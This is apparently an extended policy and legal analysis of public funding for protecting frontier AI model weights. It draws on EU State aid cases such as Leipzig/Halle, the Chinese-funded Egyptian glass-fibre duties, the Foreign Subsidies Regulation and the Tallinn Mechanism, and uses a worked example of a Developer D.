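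Executive Order 14409 is closest to self-regulation with government help, which Mitch and colleagues rate lowest for security. The order expressly avoids a mandatory licence for new models. Its critics may be right that the administration has made the tests compulsory in practice, but the tests assess what a model can do, not how well its developer guards the weights.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI (2026)*, a November proposal, calls for something closer to government-enforced standards. Federal agencies would sort AI models into hazard levels, with required safeguards for each level, as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check the safeguards. The proposal's premise is that developers will not protect the public adequately if they can set their own rules.

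### Replies to the objection

Defenders of public support reply that only governments can provide some kinds of protection. Gekker and colleagues list counterintelligence against foreign infiltrators, sites with classified protection, and attack testing with methods that private testers lack. A mandate could not make developers buy these services, because no private supplier offers them. This is an argument for the government to provide the services, but not to provide them free. The government could bill a rich developer for the time of government testers, which would leave the developer with no more money than if it had paid a commercial team the same price.

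Governments can also authorize security measures that developers cannot legally take on their own. SL4 and SL5 may require much stricter vetting of staff, but Belfield notes that American employers generally cannot discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it. A developer that voluntarily copied a weapons laboratory's hiring rules could therefore break the law. For staff vetting, a government mandate would help the developer more than a grant would.

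Another reply is that mandates burden smaller companies. Mitch and colleagues warn that very strict standards could favour well-resourced developers and keep new ones out of the market. The €100 million upgrade would cost a company with €2 billion in sales 5% of its annual revenue, but a company with €50 billion 0.2%. A law could exempt companies whose models pose little danger. Belfield would set the threshold by the computing power used in training, and expects compliance to be a small part of the cost of a frontier model. This leaves a smaller group of companies that train dangerous models on tight budgets. The government could limit its help to those companies by setting a size limit like the one for phone carriers.

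Defenders' third reason is IFP's point about competition. Competition among American developers supports a mandate at least as well as a subsidy, but competition with foreign developers is a better argument for subsidies. Mitch and colleagues point out that competitors in China may not face similar standards, so American companies could lose business under an American mandate even if they all complied. Belfield expects companies to avoid SL4 and SL5 unless the government both requires all of them to reach those levels and helps them do so.

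The choice between a mandate and public funding depends largely on the security level. Developers know roughly how to reach SL3 and can afford it, so a mandate would save public money. Nobody yet knows how to build an SL5 data centre for frontier training, so developers could not comply with a mandate now. Public research could make one possible later, and the government could publish most of the results for every developer to use. SL4 is a harder case because private investment might be enough, but even a rich company might refuse to accept the disruption. A mandate with free testing and threat intelligence would probably be cheaper at that level than grants large enough to compensate every developer for slower research.

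### Shares in return for public money

If the government pays, it could ask for shares in the developer so that taxpayers benefit if the developer does well. Whether this works depends on how much more the government pays than the developer needs.

If the state paid the full €100 million for D's upgrade, D's owners would gain €60 million, so they would accept the deal even if they had to give the state shares worth almost that much. The state's net cost would then be little more than €40 million. If D were worth about €6 billion, those shares would amount to roughly 1% of the company.

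If the state pays only €40 million, it cannot also get shares, because D merely breaks even at that price and its owners would refuse to give anything up. Buying shares at full price would help only if D wanted the upgrade but could not raise the cash. As it is, D would lose by buying the upgrade even after receiving €100 million for the shares, so it would rather spend the money on chips.

The state could offer every developer €100 million in return for €60 million worth of shares. D would then break even and its richer rival would gain €40 million, as with equal grants of €40 million. To do better, the state would have to demand more shares from the rival, which does not need the money and could refuse.

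Shares in a developer also give the government a financial interest in a company it is supposed to supervise. If the government owned a large stake, it would lose money whenever it fined the developer or delayed one of its models, and it would gain when the developer won a contract over a competitor. A 1% stake would create little conflict, but it would give the government little say over the developer's security. The government could instead write its security conditions into the grant contract, and could put any shares in an independent fund without voting rights.

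For a large project such as an SL5 data centre, owning the building is a better way for the government to get a return. It could charge rent, evict a tenant that broke the security rules, and rent the space to a competitor.

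## European airport security and the EU's State aid rules

If the US Congress wants to pay for an AI developer's security, it mainly has to appropriate the money. A government in the European Union must also comply with the EU's State aid rules, which limit how far member states can subsidise companies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules and can order a government to recover unlawful aid from the company, with interest.

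As of December 2026, no ruling on State aid for protecting model weights was publicly known. The closest comparison is airport security. Airports are businesses that compete for airlines, but they also need protection against hijackers and bombers, and the Commission and the EU courts have had to decide how much of that protection a government may pay for.

Suppose Developer D is a French company, and France wants to give it the €40 million it needs to break even on its €100 million upgrade.

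### The test in Article 107(1)

Article 107(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union generally prohibits State aid. *The new European Commission notice on the notion of State aid* (2016), a summary by the law firm CMS, lists four conditions that a measure must meet to count as State aid. The money must come from the state, give a company an economic advantage, favour certain companies over others, and both threaten competition and affect trade between member states.

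The French grant clearly meets the first condition. Free equipment or testing would too, because the treaty covers aid "in any form whatsoever". France couldn't avoid the rules by sending the money through a state-owned holding company. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2015/1469* (2014), on Leipzig/Halle airport in Saxony, treated such a company as merely a way to pass funds to the airport. Money from a government outside the EU falls under separate rules.

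The Commission would probably find that D receives an advantage, though this is less obvious because the grant leaves D exactly as well off as it would be without the upgrade. No private investor would give D €40 million for nothing, and a company gains an advantage when the state relieves it of a cost inherent to its business. The EU courts look at a measure's effects rather than its purpose, so France's wish to prevent theft would not help D. D's position would be weaker still if the law already required the upgrade, because D would then have had to spend the full €100 million anyway and the grant would leave it €40 million richer.

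A grant to D alone would be selective because it would favour one company. A programme for every French AI developer would probably also be selective, because it would favour one industry over the rest of the economy.

The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, found a market for airport infrastructure because Leipzig/Halle had competed with Brussels and with Vatry, in France, to become the parcel company DHL's European hub. D competes with other developers to sell its models across the EU, so France could hardly deny an effect on trade.

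The grant therefore looks like State aid, unless France can show that the security it pays for is not part of D's business. State aid can still be lawful, but France would normally have to notify the Commission and wait for its approval before paying.

### The Leipzig/Halle runway

The public authorities that owned Leipzig/Halle airport, the largest of which was the state of Saxony, built a second runway, and DHL moved its hub to the airport from Brussels. According to its press release *State aid* (2008), the European Commission approved about €350 million of public money for the runway but rejected guarantees worth up to €500 million that would have protected DHL if the airport failed to meet the terms of their agreement.

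Saxony, the neighbouring state of Saxony-Anhalt and the airport companies had won approval for the runway, but they still went to court to argue that the funding was not State aid. The General Court ruled against them in *Freistaat Sachsen and Land Sachsen-Anhalt* (2011), and the higher Court of Justice upheld the ruling in December 2012. According to Wilson's *Infrastructure Financing and State Aid Post Leipzig-Halle*, the Court of Justice held that operating the runway was an economic activity and that building it was inseparable from operating it. The UK government's *State Aid Law* (2015) draws from the case the general rule that building infrastructure for later commercial use is itself an economic activity.

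Germany also argued that airport charges could never recover the cost of construction, so no private investor would build a runway. The Commission replied that an activity can be economic without being profitable.

A European government that wanted to pay for an SL5 data centre might make Germany's argument, because developers may never find such a centre profitable. The argument would probably fail if developers used the centre to train models for sale.

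### What counts as a state task

The courts have also held that when a state acts as a public authority, its activities are not economic, so paying for them is generally not State aid. At airports, this public-remit doctrine covers air traffic control, police, customs, firefighting and the protection of civil aviation against "unlawful interference", such as hijacking. An airport can therefore count as a business for some activities, such as renting out a hangar, but not for others, such as providing rooms for the police.

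Lepièce (2011) read the Leipzig ruling as leaving safety and security infrastructure outside the State aid rules. The Commission later took a narrower view. In 2010 Germany notified a further €255.6 million of work at Leipzig airport and argued that most of the measures were state tasks because they protected passengers, aircraft or neighbours, but the Commission accepted this for only a few of them.

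| Measure at Leipzig/Halle | Germany's argument | The Commission's view in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxiways | They prevent accidents | Business, because they let the airport handle its traffic |
| Noise protection for nearby homes | The state must protect residents | Business, because the airport could not fly at night without it |
| Snow-clearing equipment | It keeps the runways safe | Business, as a normal running cost |
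| Fire station | Fire safety is a public function | State task |
| Heliport for rescue flights | It helps air rescue | State task |
| Rebuilt checkpoint, and cameras and detectors for the fence | They protect against attacks | Possibly a state task, but German law leaves most types of cost with the airport |

The ruling on noise is a problem for France. Germany called protecting people from aircraft noise one of the state's fundamental duties, but the Commission treated it as a cost of running a night-time cargo airport. By the same reasoning, D creates a hazard when it trains a powerful model, and protecting outsiders from that hazard is a cost of D's business. France could reply that an airport makes its own noise, whereas a thief would have to attack D before anyone got hurt, which makes weight theft more like hijacking.

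Even for a genuine state task, the state may pay no more than the task costs. A company that also does ordinary business must keep separate accounts, so that public money for the task can't fund the rest of the business. Such accounts could show that D spent the grant on security but, like the invoices from American phone carriers, not what D would have spent without it.

### Who normally pays

Payment for a state task can also be State aid if it breaches either of two further limits. The first forbids undue discrimination between operators. German law let the federal government cover the cost of air traffic control and weather services only at airports it had officially recognised as needing them. Leipzig/Halle was one of these, and airports without that recognition had to pay for the services themselves. The Commission found that this gave Leipzig/Halle an advantage, even though weather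 forecasting can be a non-economic activity.

France would run into the same problem if it paid to protect D against spies but left a second French developer to buy its own protection. The Commission compares operators under "a given legal order", which suggests that France would not have to match what Germany or Italy did for their developers. A scheme open to all developers in France on equal terms would satisfy this limit, although D's richer rival would still gain the most.

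The other limit concerns costs that operators normally bear under national law. Germany wanted to add motion detectors and video surveillance to the airport's perimeter fence, and argued that such security was a state task under the Commission's settled practice. But Germany's aviation security law allowed the authorities to reimburse only the cost of rooms and premises for certain official security work. The airport had to pay for everything else, so public money for the detectors would have covered one of the airport's own costs.

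Fire protection and perimeter security are both meant to prevent disasters, but the Commission treated the fire station differently because no German law strictly required the airport to pay for it, and regional governments usually did. A government may therefore be able to make more of an operator's security eligible for public money by changing its own law, as long as it treats all operators alike.

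Both limits appear in the Commission's 2014 aviation guidelines, which were still in use in 2026. CMS's *The European Commission has authorised operating aid for Erfurt Airport in Germany* (2026) reports that the Commission applied them in June to approve a €6 million grant. By then the Commission had published a draft to replace them, and The Brussels Times' *EU mulls stricter state aid rules for aviation amid sustainability push* (2026) reported that it planned to adopt the final version in early 2027. The new guidelines are unlikely to abolish the public-remit doctrine, which comes from the courts. Both the current and new guidelines cover only air transport, so France could use them only as an analogy.

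### Whether stopping foreign spies is a state task

France could argue that D should not have to defeat a hostile intelligence service by itself, just as an airport doesn't need its own army to deal with terrorists. Catching foreign spies is a central task of any state. In the worked example, outsiders would also bear €3,000 million of the €3,600 million in damage.

Lexxion's commentary *The New Guidelines on State Aid to Airports and Airlines* argues that security, immigration and customs checks cost airports money only because governments require them. An airport could function without such checks, and its operator has no interest in who enters the country. D, however, has its own reason to protect its weights, because a theft would cost it €600 million. It would need locks, passwords and guards even if no government asked for them, so at least part of weight security is inherent to its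 business.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, further weakens France's argument. The Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. Models with systemic risk are broadly the most advanced ones, and the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, which explains the duty, lists model theft among the threats providers should consider and suggests securing the weights.

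If one of D's models falls into this category, D is in a similar position to the airport with its fence. The law makes security D's responsibility, so French money that helps D comply relieves it of a cost it would otherwise have to bear. The Commission said in the Leipzig case that the costs of meeting regulatory requirements do not fall within the public remit. Germany could have changed its aviation security law to take over the cost of the fence, but D's obligation comes from an EU regulation, which France cannot rewrite.

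The Act does not define "adequate". Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose security rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A developer that signs the Code must say which attackers it intends to stop. These attackers must include non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors". The Code does not explicitly name states, but the developer must also consider what its models can do, and a company with one of the world's strongest cyber models would struggle to argue that it did not expect foreign spies to target it.

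The Code lists many of the measures that a grant might buy, including a register of every place where the weights are stored, background checks on staff, and frequent test attacks. It also calls for developers to protect weights "as appropriate" while chips are using them, a measure that RAND places at SL4. Developers may use alternatives that achieve the same purpose.

France would have a better case if D paid for everything up to SL3 and the grant covered only the extra cost of resisting the most capable states. France could then argue that this extra security goes beyond what is "adequate" for a private company. The Commission could answer that adequate protection for a model that states want to steal must include protection against states. The wording of the Act and the Code allows either reading, and no publicly known ruling has settled which is correct.

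The Code's security commitment does not cover a model that is less capable than one whose weights are free to download. If D had such a model, it could show that the Code did not require it to guard the weights, but France would have little reason to pay for guarding them.

It is clearer to divide the costs by who does the work. French counter-intelligence officers who look for foreign agents or warn D of an attack are doing the state's job. France can pay their salaries without subsidising D, as long as it offers the same help to other developers. Providing D's servers, chips and locks is harder to describe as the state's job.

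Some buildings serve both purposes. Lexxion discusses a case about a Belgian airport in which 7% of the cost of a new terminal could count as non-economic because police, customs officers, security screeners and similar officials occupied 7% of its floor area. If French officers used 5% of a €200 million data centre, France could pay €10 million under this method. Lexxion considered floor area a reasonable measure for buildings but less so for equipment. Floor area would be useless for encryption, which protects D's business and the public at the same time.

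### Small grants and exempt categories

If the grant is State aid, France needs a lawful way to pay it. The simplest is to stay under the general ceiling that the Commission set in 2023. A member state can give a company up to €300,000 over three years without notifying anyone, because aid on that scale is presumed not to affect trade or competition. Companies under the same control share one allowance. The allowance would pay for an outside security review at most, and D's €40 million is more than 130 times as large.

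The General Block Exemption Regulation (GBER) allows larger grants in listed categories without prior approval. According to Lexxion's *The Draft New GBER*, the current regulation expires at the end of 2026, and the draft replacement adds an "applied research" category. The European Commission planned to adopt the new version by then and bring it into force on 1 January 2027. A government that designs a programme around the old categories would need to check them against the new text.

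Research is the most promising category, since part of SL4 and most of SL5 still require new technology. Under the expiring regulation, the basic rate for a large company is 50% of the cost of industrial research and 25% of the cost of experimental development, such as building prototypes. But D would mostly be buying and installing existing equipment, which is not research. Even if its entire €100 million upgrade counted as experimental development, France could pay only €25 million at the basic rate, and D would still refuse. The largest research grants also need individual approval, whatever the rate.

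France might also call weight security a service of general economic interest, a service that the public needs and the market would not adequately provide. The state can compensate a company for providing such a service. CMS's *European Commission adopts new SGEI decision on public service compensation* describes a revised decision of December 2025 that exempts some of these payments from notification. In the Leipzig case, the Commission noted that Germany could use this route to give the airport specific duties in emergencies. But D would be guarding its own property, which is hard to call a public service. An independent company that ran a secure data centre for any qualifying developer would have a stronger case for being treated as a public service provider.

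### Projects of common European interest

Article 107(3)(b) of the treaty lets the Commission approve aid for an important project of common European interest. Governments have used this route for batteries and microchips. Under the Commission's 2021 criteria, a project normally needs at least four member states, and its benefits must reach well beyond the companies and countries that receive the money. The companies must also pay a substantial share of the cost, and the work must go beyond the state of the art.

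A security upgrade at one French company would not qualify. A joint effort by several countries to develop tamper-resistant chips or SL5 servers might, because every developer could eventually buy them. But the requirement to spread the benefits would be hard to reconcile with secrecy. A chip company can publish research without making its factory less secure, but a developer that published how it detects intruders would help future intruders avoid detection. The project could share the components and keep each developer's own security arrangements secret.

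### Asking the Commission for approval

France could ask the Commission to approve the grant. Article 107(3)(c) allows aid that develops an economic activity without harming trade to an extent contrary to the common interest. For the later work at Leipzig/Halle, the Commission asked whether the project served a clear objective, whether the aid was necessary and no larger than it had to be, how much it would harm competing airports, and whether all airlines had equal access.

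The answers to several of these questions favor D's grant. It has a clear purpose, and €40 million is the least that would persuade D to buy the upgrade. A €100 million grant would be more than D needs, and the richer rival would not need a grant. But France would have to prove this from the companies' own figures.

Here too, if the AI Act already obliges D to install the upgrade, the Commission could say that the grant is unnecessary because it changes nothing. France would again do better to fund only measures that clearly exceed D's legal duty.

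Access could matter even more for a shared facility. The Commission approved public money for the runway, which other airlines could use, but rejected the DHL guarantees, which favoured one company, even though both were parts of the same plan. A residents' group later complained that DHL was almost the only user of the new runway, while several airlines said that access was fair. A secure data centre that was formally open to every developer but full of D's chips would probably attract similar complaints.

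Approval can also take a long time. Germany notified its plans for Leipzig/Halle in April 2010 and received a decision in July 2014. In the meantime, the airport's public owners financed the work with loans that they intended to turn into capital. Approval of the much smaller grant to Erfurt took about five months. Even five months is long in AI, and after four years D might have replaced the model that the upgrade was for. If France paid before approval, D might have to return money that it had already spent.

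### Buying something at the market price

France gives no State aid if it buys something it needs on terms that a private buyer would accept. The French defence ministry, for example, might want to use D's model on sensitive documents and insist that D protect it to SL4. If D won an open tender, the price could include the €40 million that makes the upgrade worthwhile. D's other customers would benefit too, but that alone would not make the price excessive.

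The contract would have to cover every copy of the weights, not only those on the servers the ministry used. France would also have to need the service at roughly the price it paid, since a large contract for something nobody used would in effect be a grant. D's size matters because a government can more easily find plausible reasons to buy from a large AI supplier than from a small one.

A loan can also be free of aid if its terms match what a private lender would offer. The Commission checked the loans at Leipzig/Halle by examining the airport's creditworthiness and comparing the interest rate with market data. It had doubted Germany's evidence, which included non-binding offers emailed by banks. A market-rate loan would not help D, though, because D would have to repay €100 million plus interest for an upgrade worth €60 million to it.

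### The essential-security exception

Article 346 of the treaty lets a member state depart from EU rules to protect its essential security interests, and a French government worried about foreign spies would naturally turn to it. The state may withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to those interests. It may also take necessary measures connected with the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material, provided that the measures do not harm competition in products that are not specifically military. A list that the member states drew up in 1958 sets out the military products.

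In 2003, in a case about Spanish support for an arms manufacturer, the court now called the General Court accepted that a state relying on the exception for listed military products did not have to notify its aid. The EU courts have been stricter with products that also have civilian uses. In 2008 the Court of Justice rejected Italy's attempt to use the exception to buy helicopters without a tender, because their military use was uncertain. That case concerned public purchasing, but its reasoning could also apply to a government that claims the exception for aid to a general-purpose product.

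D's model is a general-purpose product. Banks and hospitals may use the same weights as the army, so a grant to protect those weights would affect competition in the civilian market, which the exception forbids. France would have a better case if D trained a separate model for weapons and sold it only to the armed forces, but the grant would then protect only that model. If the Commission thought France was misusing the exception, it could take the matter directly to the Court of Justice. There is no publicly known ruling on whether model weights can count as war material.

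The part of Article 346 on information may be more useful. A full application for approval might explain how an attacker could get into D's network and why the upgrade would stop them. France could notify the grant, tell the Commission about the costs and the effects on competition, and withhold the technical details. The Commission would then find it harder to judge whether D needed the whole €40 million.

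## Chinese-funded factories in Egypt and the law on subsidies to foreign firms

The EU's State aid rules cover only money from member states. If the United States paid for Developer D's security upgrade in France, it would be giving a cross-border subsidy, which is one state's subsidy to a firm producing in another. Governments long gave such subsidies little attention because few governments wanted to support factories abroad. That changed when Chinese state companies began making glass fibre in Egypt with Chinese state money and selling it to Europe.

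### The zone near the Suez Canal

Jushi Egypt and Hengshi Egypt make glass-fibre products for wind turbines, cars and boats. Both are legally Egyptian companies, but the Chinese state owns them through a chain of parent companies. They operate in a special economic zone of about seven square kilometres that China and Egypt jointly run.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/870* (2020) traces the zone to 1997, when the Chinese and Egyptian prime ministers agreed to develop it. Little happened until 2008, when a joint company that was 80% Chinese-owned took over. In 2016 the two governments signed a formal agreement. Egypt provided land, labour and tax breaks, and China promised to encourage its financial institutions to lend to projects in the zone. Egypt also agreed to let China designate the zone as one of its official overseas zones, which made Jushi Egypt eligible for cheap loans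 from Chinese state banks. Officials from both countries sat on committees meant to help companies there find finance.

Egypt wanted jobs and exports but lacked the money to develop the zone itself. Jushi's Chinese parent wanted to limit the effect of extra duties, which the EU had charged on Chinese glass fibre since 2011. It told bond investors in 2014 that supplying markets with such duties from Egypt would greatly reduce their effect.

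### How Chinese money became an Egyptian subsidy

European producers complained, and in June 2020 the Commission imposed countervailing duties, which are import charges meant to cancel out a subsidy. The rates were 13.1% on Jushi Egypt's glass fibre and 10.9% on the two companies' fabrics. The duties covered Egypt's own land and tax breaks as well as the Chinese finance, so the rates overstate the value of the Chinese finance alone.

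EU law allowed duties against subsidies from the government of the country where a product was made or from which it was exported, but the fibre came from Egypt and the loans came from China. The Commission therefore relied on a principle from the international law of state responsibility, under which a state is responsible for conduct that it "acknowledges and adopts" as its own. It argued that Egypt had done this by welcoming Chinese finance at presidential level and signing the 2016 agreement.

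Egypt replied that it could not be expected to supply information about banks outside its jurisdiction. China did not respond to the Commission's invitation to take part, and the Commission filled some gaps with the facts it had. A government that hosts foreign-funded security work could likewise be asked for documents that only the donor holds, many of which would be secret.

The companies went to court and lost twice. The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed their final appeals in *Hengshi Egypt Fiberglass Fabrics and Jushi Egypt for Fiberglass Industry v Commission* (2024, Joined Cases C-269/23 P and C-272/23 P). They had argued that a subsidy "granted" by Egypt had to come from Egypt or from a private body acting on Egypt's instructions.

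The Court based its answer on the ordinary meaning of the verb "grant". A government grants money to a company if it formally gives the money or in practice allows the company to benefit from it. Either way, the government's conduct must play "a decisive role", but it need not be the only cause of the payment. Money from China could therefore count as a subsidy granted by Egypt.

The judges gave examples of conduct that could be enough, including a law, decision or authorisation that the company needs to receive the foreign money. The company may need it for legal reasons, or because the foreign donor has made payment conditional on the host's approval. The second case matters for security aid, since a careful donor would usually ask for the host government's approval before sending engineers into an important company.

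The Court also considered whether its approach was fair to the host. It noted that Egypt could take part in the investigation, consult China, and end or limit the subsidy by changing its own conduct. Those options exist in principle, but a host that depends on a donor's money may not be able to change the terms without losing it.

### Indonesia's challenge at the WTO

When the Court ruled, the World Trade Organization (WTO) had not yet decided whether its subsidies agreement allowed this. The WTO considered a similar case the following year. The Commission had imposed duties on stainless steel from Indonesia, where a Chinese-owned producer had received loans, equipment and investment from Chinese sources. This support accounted for 7.92 percentage points of the subsidy rate. The Commission said Indonesia had "induced" China to provide it by making it a condition of access to Indonesian nickel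 ore.

Indonesia complained, and in October 2025 a WTO panel found in its favour on this point. According to the law firm ELP's *European Union* (2025), the panel read the first article of the subsidies agreement as a single list of both the kinds of contribution that count and the circumstances in which someone else's conduct counts as a government's. The article covers a private body that acts on a government's instructions but does not mention one government persuading another.

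The panel examined only the Commission's "inducement" method and did not rule out attributing one state's money to another on different facts. It also left open whether a country can impose duties on a cross-border subsidy without first attributing it to the host country. Rubini (2026), in *WTO Panel Report, European Union — Countervailing and Anti-Dumping Duties on Stainless Steel*, argues that the case even made it possible to use international rules on attribution to widen the WTO's subsidy rules.

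The EU appealed the WTO ruling in November 2025. The Jakarta Post's *EU appeals WTO ruling in Indonesia steel standoff* (2025) explains that the appeal suspended the ruling indefinitely, because the WTO's appeals body has not functioned since 2019. The EU courts take account of how the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body interprets the agreement, but that body cannot adopt a report under appeal. The 2024 judgment therefore remains the law in the EU.

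### The American rule change

The US Commerce Department ruled out most cases of this kind in 1998. According to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Finalizes Major Overhaul of U.S. Trade Remedy Regulations* (2024), the department did not believe governments would spend their own taxpayers' money on production in another country. It withdrew the restriction in a rule that took effect on 24 April 2024.

The American approach is more direct than the European one, because the Commerce Department can treat a subsidy to a Vietnamese factory as Chinese without arguing that Vietnam granted it. In its *U.S. Oral Statement* (2024) in the Indonesian case, the US trade representative's office argued that countries should not lose the right to impose duties just because another government paid the subsidy.

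International Trade Today's *AD/CVD Petitioners Rejoice, Respondents Recoil in Response to New Commerce Regulations* (2024) reported that Mexico doubted whether WTO law allows this, and that the trade lawyer Tim Brightbill replied that the United States was only doing what the EU already did. The panel later ruled against the EU, which weakens his reply but does not settle whether WTO law allows the American approach, since that approach does not rely on inducement.

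Commerce used its new freedom in a case on solar cells from Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, finding in April 2025 that some manufacturers there had benefited from Chinese government subsidies. The subsidy rates for some Cambodian companies exceeded 3,000%, but those companies had stopped cooperating with the investigation. Rates that high are largely a penalty for withholding evidence, so they are a poor measure of how much China paid.

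### Why online models escape these duties

Countervailing duties apply to goods, and customs officers collect them at the border. A European customer who sends a question to a model in another country imports a service, which does not pass through customs.

The WTO's agreement on services has no equivalent of countervailing duties. Its members recognised in the 1990s that subsidies can distort trade in services and promised to negotiate rules, but as of December 2026 they had not agreed on any. The agreement may, however, require a country to offer foreign suppliers the same subsidies as its own companies in sectors it has opened to them, unless it has reserved the right not to. This could help a foreign developer with an office in the subsidising country, but not a competitor elsewhere that loses customers.

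Even for goods, it is unclear how the subsidies agreement treats a donor that pays a company abroad. The agreement defines a subsidy as a contribution by a government or public body "within the territory of a Member". This could refer only to the location of the public body, in which case the recipient could be anywhere. But other countries can act against a subsidy only if it is also specific to companies "within the jurisdiction of the granting authority", and D in France is not obviously within American jurisdiction. The Court of Justice read the two provisions together and concluded that the subsidy generally had to come from the government of the country where the product was made or exported, which is why it mattered so much that the Chinese money was attributed to Egypt.

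A developer could still face duties if it sold a physical product. Suppose D were British and sold servers with its model preinstalled to European hospitals that wanted to keep patient data on their own premises. If the upgrade lasted four years, a €40 million grant would be worth €10 million a year, or 0.5% of D's annual sales if those were €2 billion. WTO rules require an investigation to end if the subsidy is below 1%, so D would pay no duty. A €100 million grant would come to 1.25%, and D could face a duty if its servers also harmed European producers. Jushi's position was very different because cheap finance for a factory lowers the cost of every tonne the factory makes.

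### The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation

The EU partly closed the gap for services with its Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which has applied since July 2023. It covers any company doing business in the EU that receives a subsidy from a non-EU government, whatever the company sells and wherever it is based. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell in the EU, so US government funding for their security in the United States could fall under the regulation.

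The regulation defines a financial contribution broadly, and includes grants, loans, tax exemptions, and goods or services that a government provides or buys. A contribution becomes a foreign subsidy if it gives the company a benefit it could not have obtained on the market and is limited to certain companies or industries. If the US Defense Department bought access to D's model at the market price, that would be a contribution but not a subsidy.

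Attack testing by the United States government could be a subsidy in kind. The Commission could value ordinary testing at its market price, but testing with classified methods has no market price, and the United States would be reluctant to explain what it had done.

The Commission can investigate a foreign subsidy on its own initiative and has up to ten years to do so. Companies must notify the Commission before certain large mergers and public tenders.

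| Situation | Threshold | US grant of €40 million | US grant of €100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation by the Commission | No minimum, but distortion is unlikely if subsidies total €4 million or less over three years | Possible | Possible |
| Merger or takeover | A company being acquired or merging has EU sales of at least €500 million, and those involved received over €50 million in foreign contributions in three years | Not enough by itself | Enough |
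| Public tender | The contract is worth at least €250 million, and the bidder received at least €4 million from one non-EU country in three years | Enough | Enough |

All contributions count toward the thresholds for mergers and tenders, including payments at market prices. D could therefore exceed the €50 million threshold with a €40 million grant and €11 million of ordinary sales to American agencies.

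The United States could pay D €40 million immediately, because the foreign grant itself needs no prior approval. France would normally have to notify the Commission and wait before paying the same amount. The foreign donor could therefore pay sooner, but D would be less certain of keeping the money.

### Paying D €40 million or €100 million

Either grant would probably be a foreign subsidy, for much the same reasons that a French grant would probably be State aid. The Commission would then have to decide whether the grant distorts competition. It would consider whether the money could improve D's competitive position in the EU and whether this actually or potentially harms competition there. The subsidy's size, purpose and any conditions on its use matter. Guidelines that the Commission adopted in January 2026 also recognise that, because money is fungible, a subsidy can help a company in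 the EU indirectly by freeing other money to spend there.

D would have a good defence of the €40 million grant, because the grant only lets it break even. The Commission could reply that better security might win D customers such as banks, a gain that isn't in the worked example.

The €100 million grant is harder to defend because it leaves D €60 million better off, and it would do so even if D had to spend every euro of it on security.

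If the Commission finds a distortion, it can weigh the harm against the subsidy's benefits. It considers how the subsidy helps the subsidised activity develop in the EU and any wider effects on policy goals, especially the EU's own. Preventing theft of model weights could be one such benefit, but it counts for less if much of the damage from a theft would occur outside the EU. An American grant that serves US interests may therefore have little benefit for the Commission to weigh against the distortion.

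Both grants buy the same security, so the extra €60 million adds to the distortion without any added benefit. In principle, the Commission could accept €40 million and ask D to repay the rest with interest. The repayment would go to the American government, which might return it in another form, so the Commission would have to check that the repayment was genuine. A grant to D's richer rival would have no security benefit to weigh against the distortion, because the rival needs no help.

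As with State aid, the Commission would have to rely largely on D's own figures. If D or the American government withheld information, the Commission could decide on the facts available, as it did with Egypt.

The Commission can also impose or accept other conditions. In September 2024 it allowed the Emirati telecoms group e& to buy most of the European company PPF Telecom, after e& agreed to give up an unlimited state guarantee and limit its funding of PPF's business in the EU. A similar separation would be difficult for D, because it uses the same weights to serve customers inside and outside the EU. The Commission could more easily require a subsidised data centre to rent space to other developers on fair terms.

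### When the host's consent counts against it

A host government that formally agrees to foreign security aid can decide who enters the country and what they may do there. It can also reassure voters that a foreign power is not meddling in an important company. But under the Court's reasoning in the Egyptian case, the same agreement may be evidence that the host granted the subsidy.

Under the 1992 agreement on American nuclear aid, Russia admitted American contractors, exempted their work from tax and let equipment in without customs duties. A similar agreement for a British Developer D would give the company foreign help with the host government's support, much as Egypt's agreement with China did. If the United States refused to pay until Britain signed, Britain's signature would be the kind of authorisation that the Court described. If D exported servers to the EU, the Commission could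 then try to treat the American money as a British subsidy.

The Commission would still have a weaker case than it had against Egypt, which provided land and tax breaks, agreed to a framework for Chinese finance and helped to run the zone for years. Signing one security agreement is much less involvement, and the Commission would have to show that it was decisive. In the Indonesian case, Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) warned in its *Third party oral statement of Australia* (2024) that broad attribution could make it harder for states to attract investment. Australia also cited Japan's view that most foreign-backed energy and infrastructure projects should not count as subsidies from the host. The same concern applies to security aid, since governments may refuse useful help if accepting it exposes their exporters to duties.

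Britain could reduce the risk by agreeing only to the security arrangements, such as visits and clearances, and leaving the grant to a contract between D and the United States. This would work only if the grant did not depend in practice on Britain's approval, since the Court looks beyond the wording of an agreement. Britain would also give up some control, because it could no longer block the grant by refusing to sign.

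Under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, the host country's consent makes little difference, because the Commission can act against the American subsidy without attributing it to anyone else. If Developer D is French, the route the money takes matters more. If the United States gave €40 million to a French agency and let the agency choose the recipient, the Commission might treat the money as a French state resource, which would bring the grant under the State aid rules. If the United States paid D directly, D would avoid the wait for State aid approval, but France would have less say over how D used the money.

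## Cyber aid to private operators in Ukraine and the EU Cybersecurity Reserve

Two programmes already use outside public money to protect computer networks that may belong to private companies. A group of mostly Western governments uses the Tallinn Mechanism to pay for defending Ukrainian networks against Russian hackers. The EU Cybersecurity Reserve keeps private security firms on call for serious cyberattacks in EU member states and two neighbouring countries. Both programmes needed rules on which operators get help, who may enter their systems and who controls the money. A foreign donor to Developer D would need similar rules.

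### The money for Ukraine

Russian attacks have hit companies as well as the Ukrainian state. EU Cyber Direct's *From National Initiatives to Regional Impact*, an account of the mechanism's first three years, describes an attack on 15 banks in February 2022. On the eve of the full-scale invasion that month, hackers also hit KA-SAT, a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. At first, foreign help came through separate projects with little coordination. In May 2023, at Estonia's initiative, Ukraine and ten other countries agreed to coordinate civilian cyber aid, and they launched the mechanism that December.

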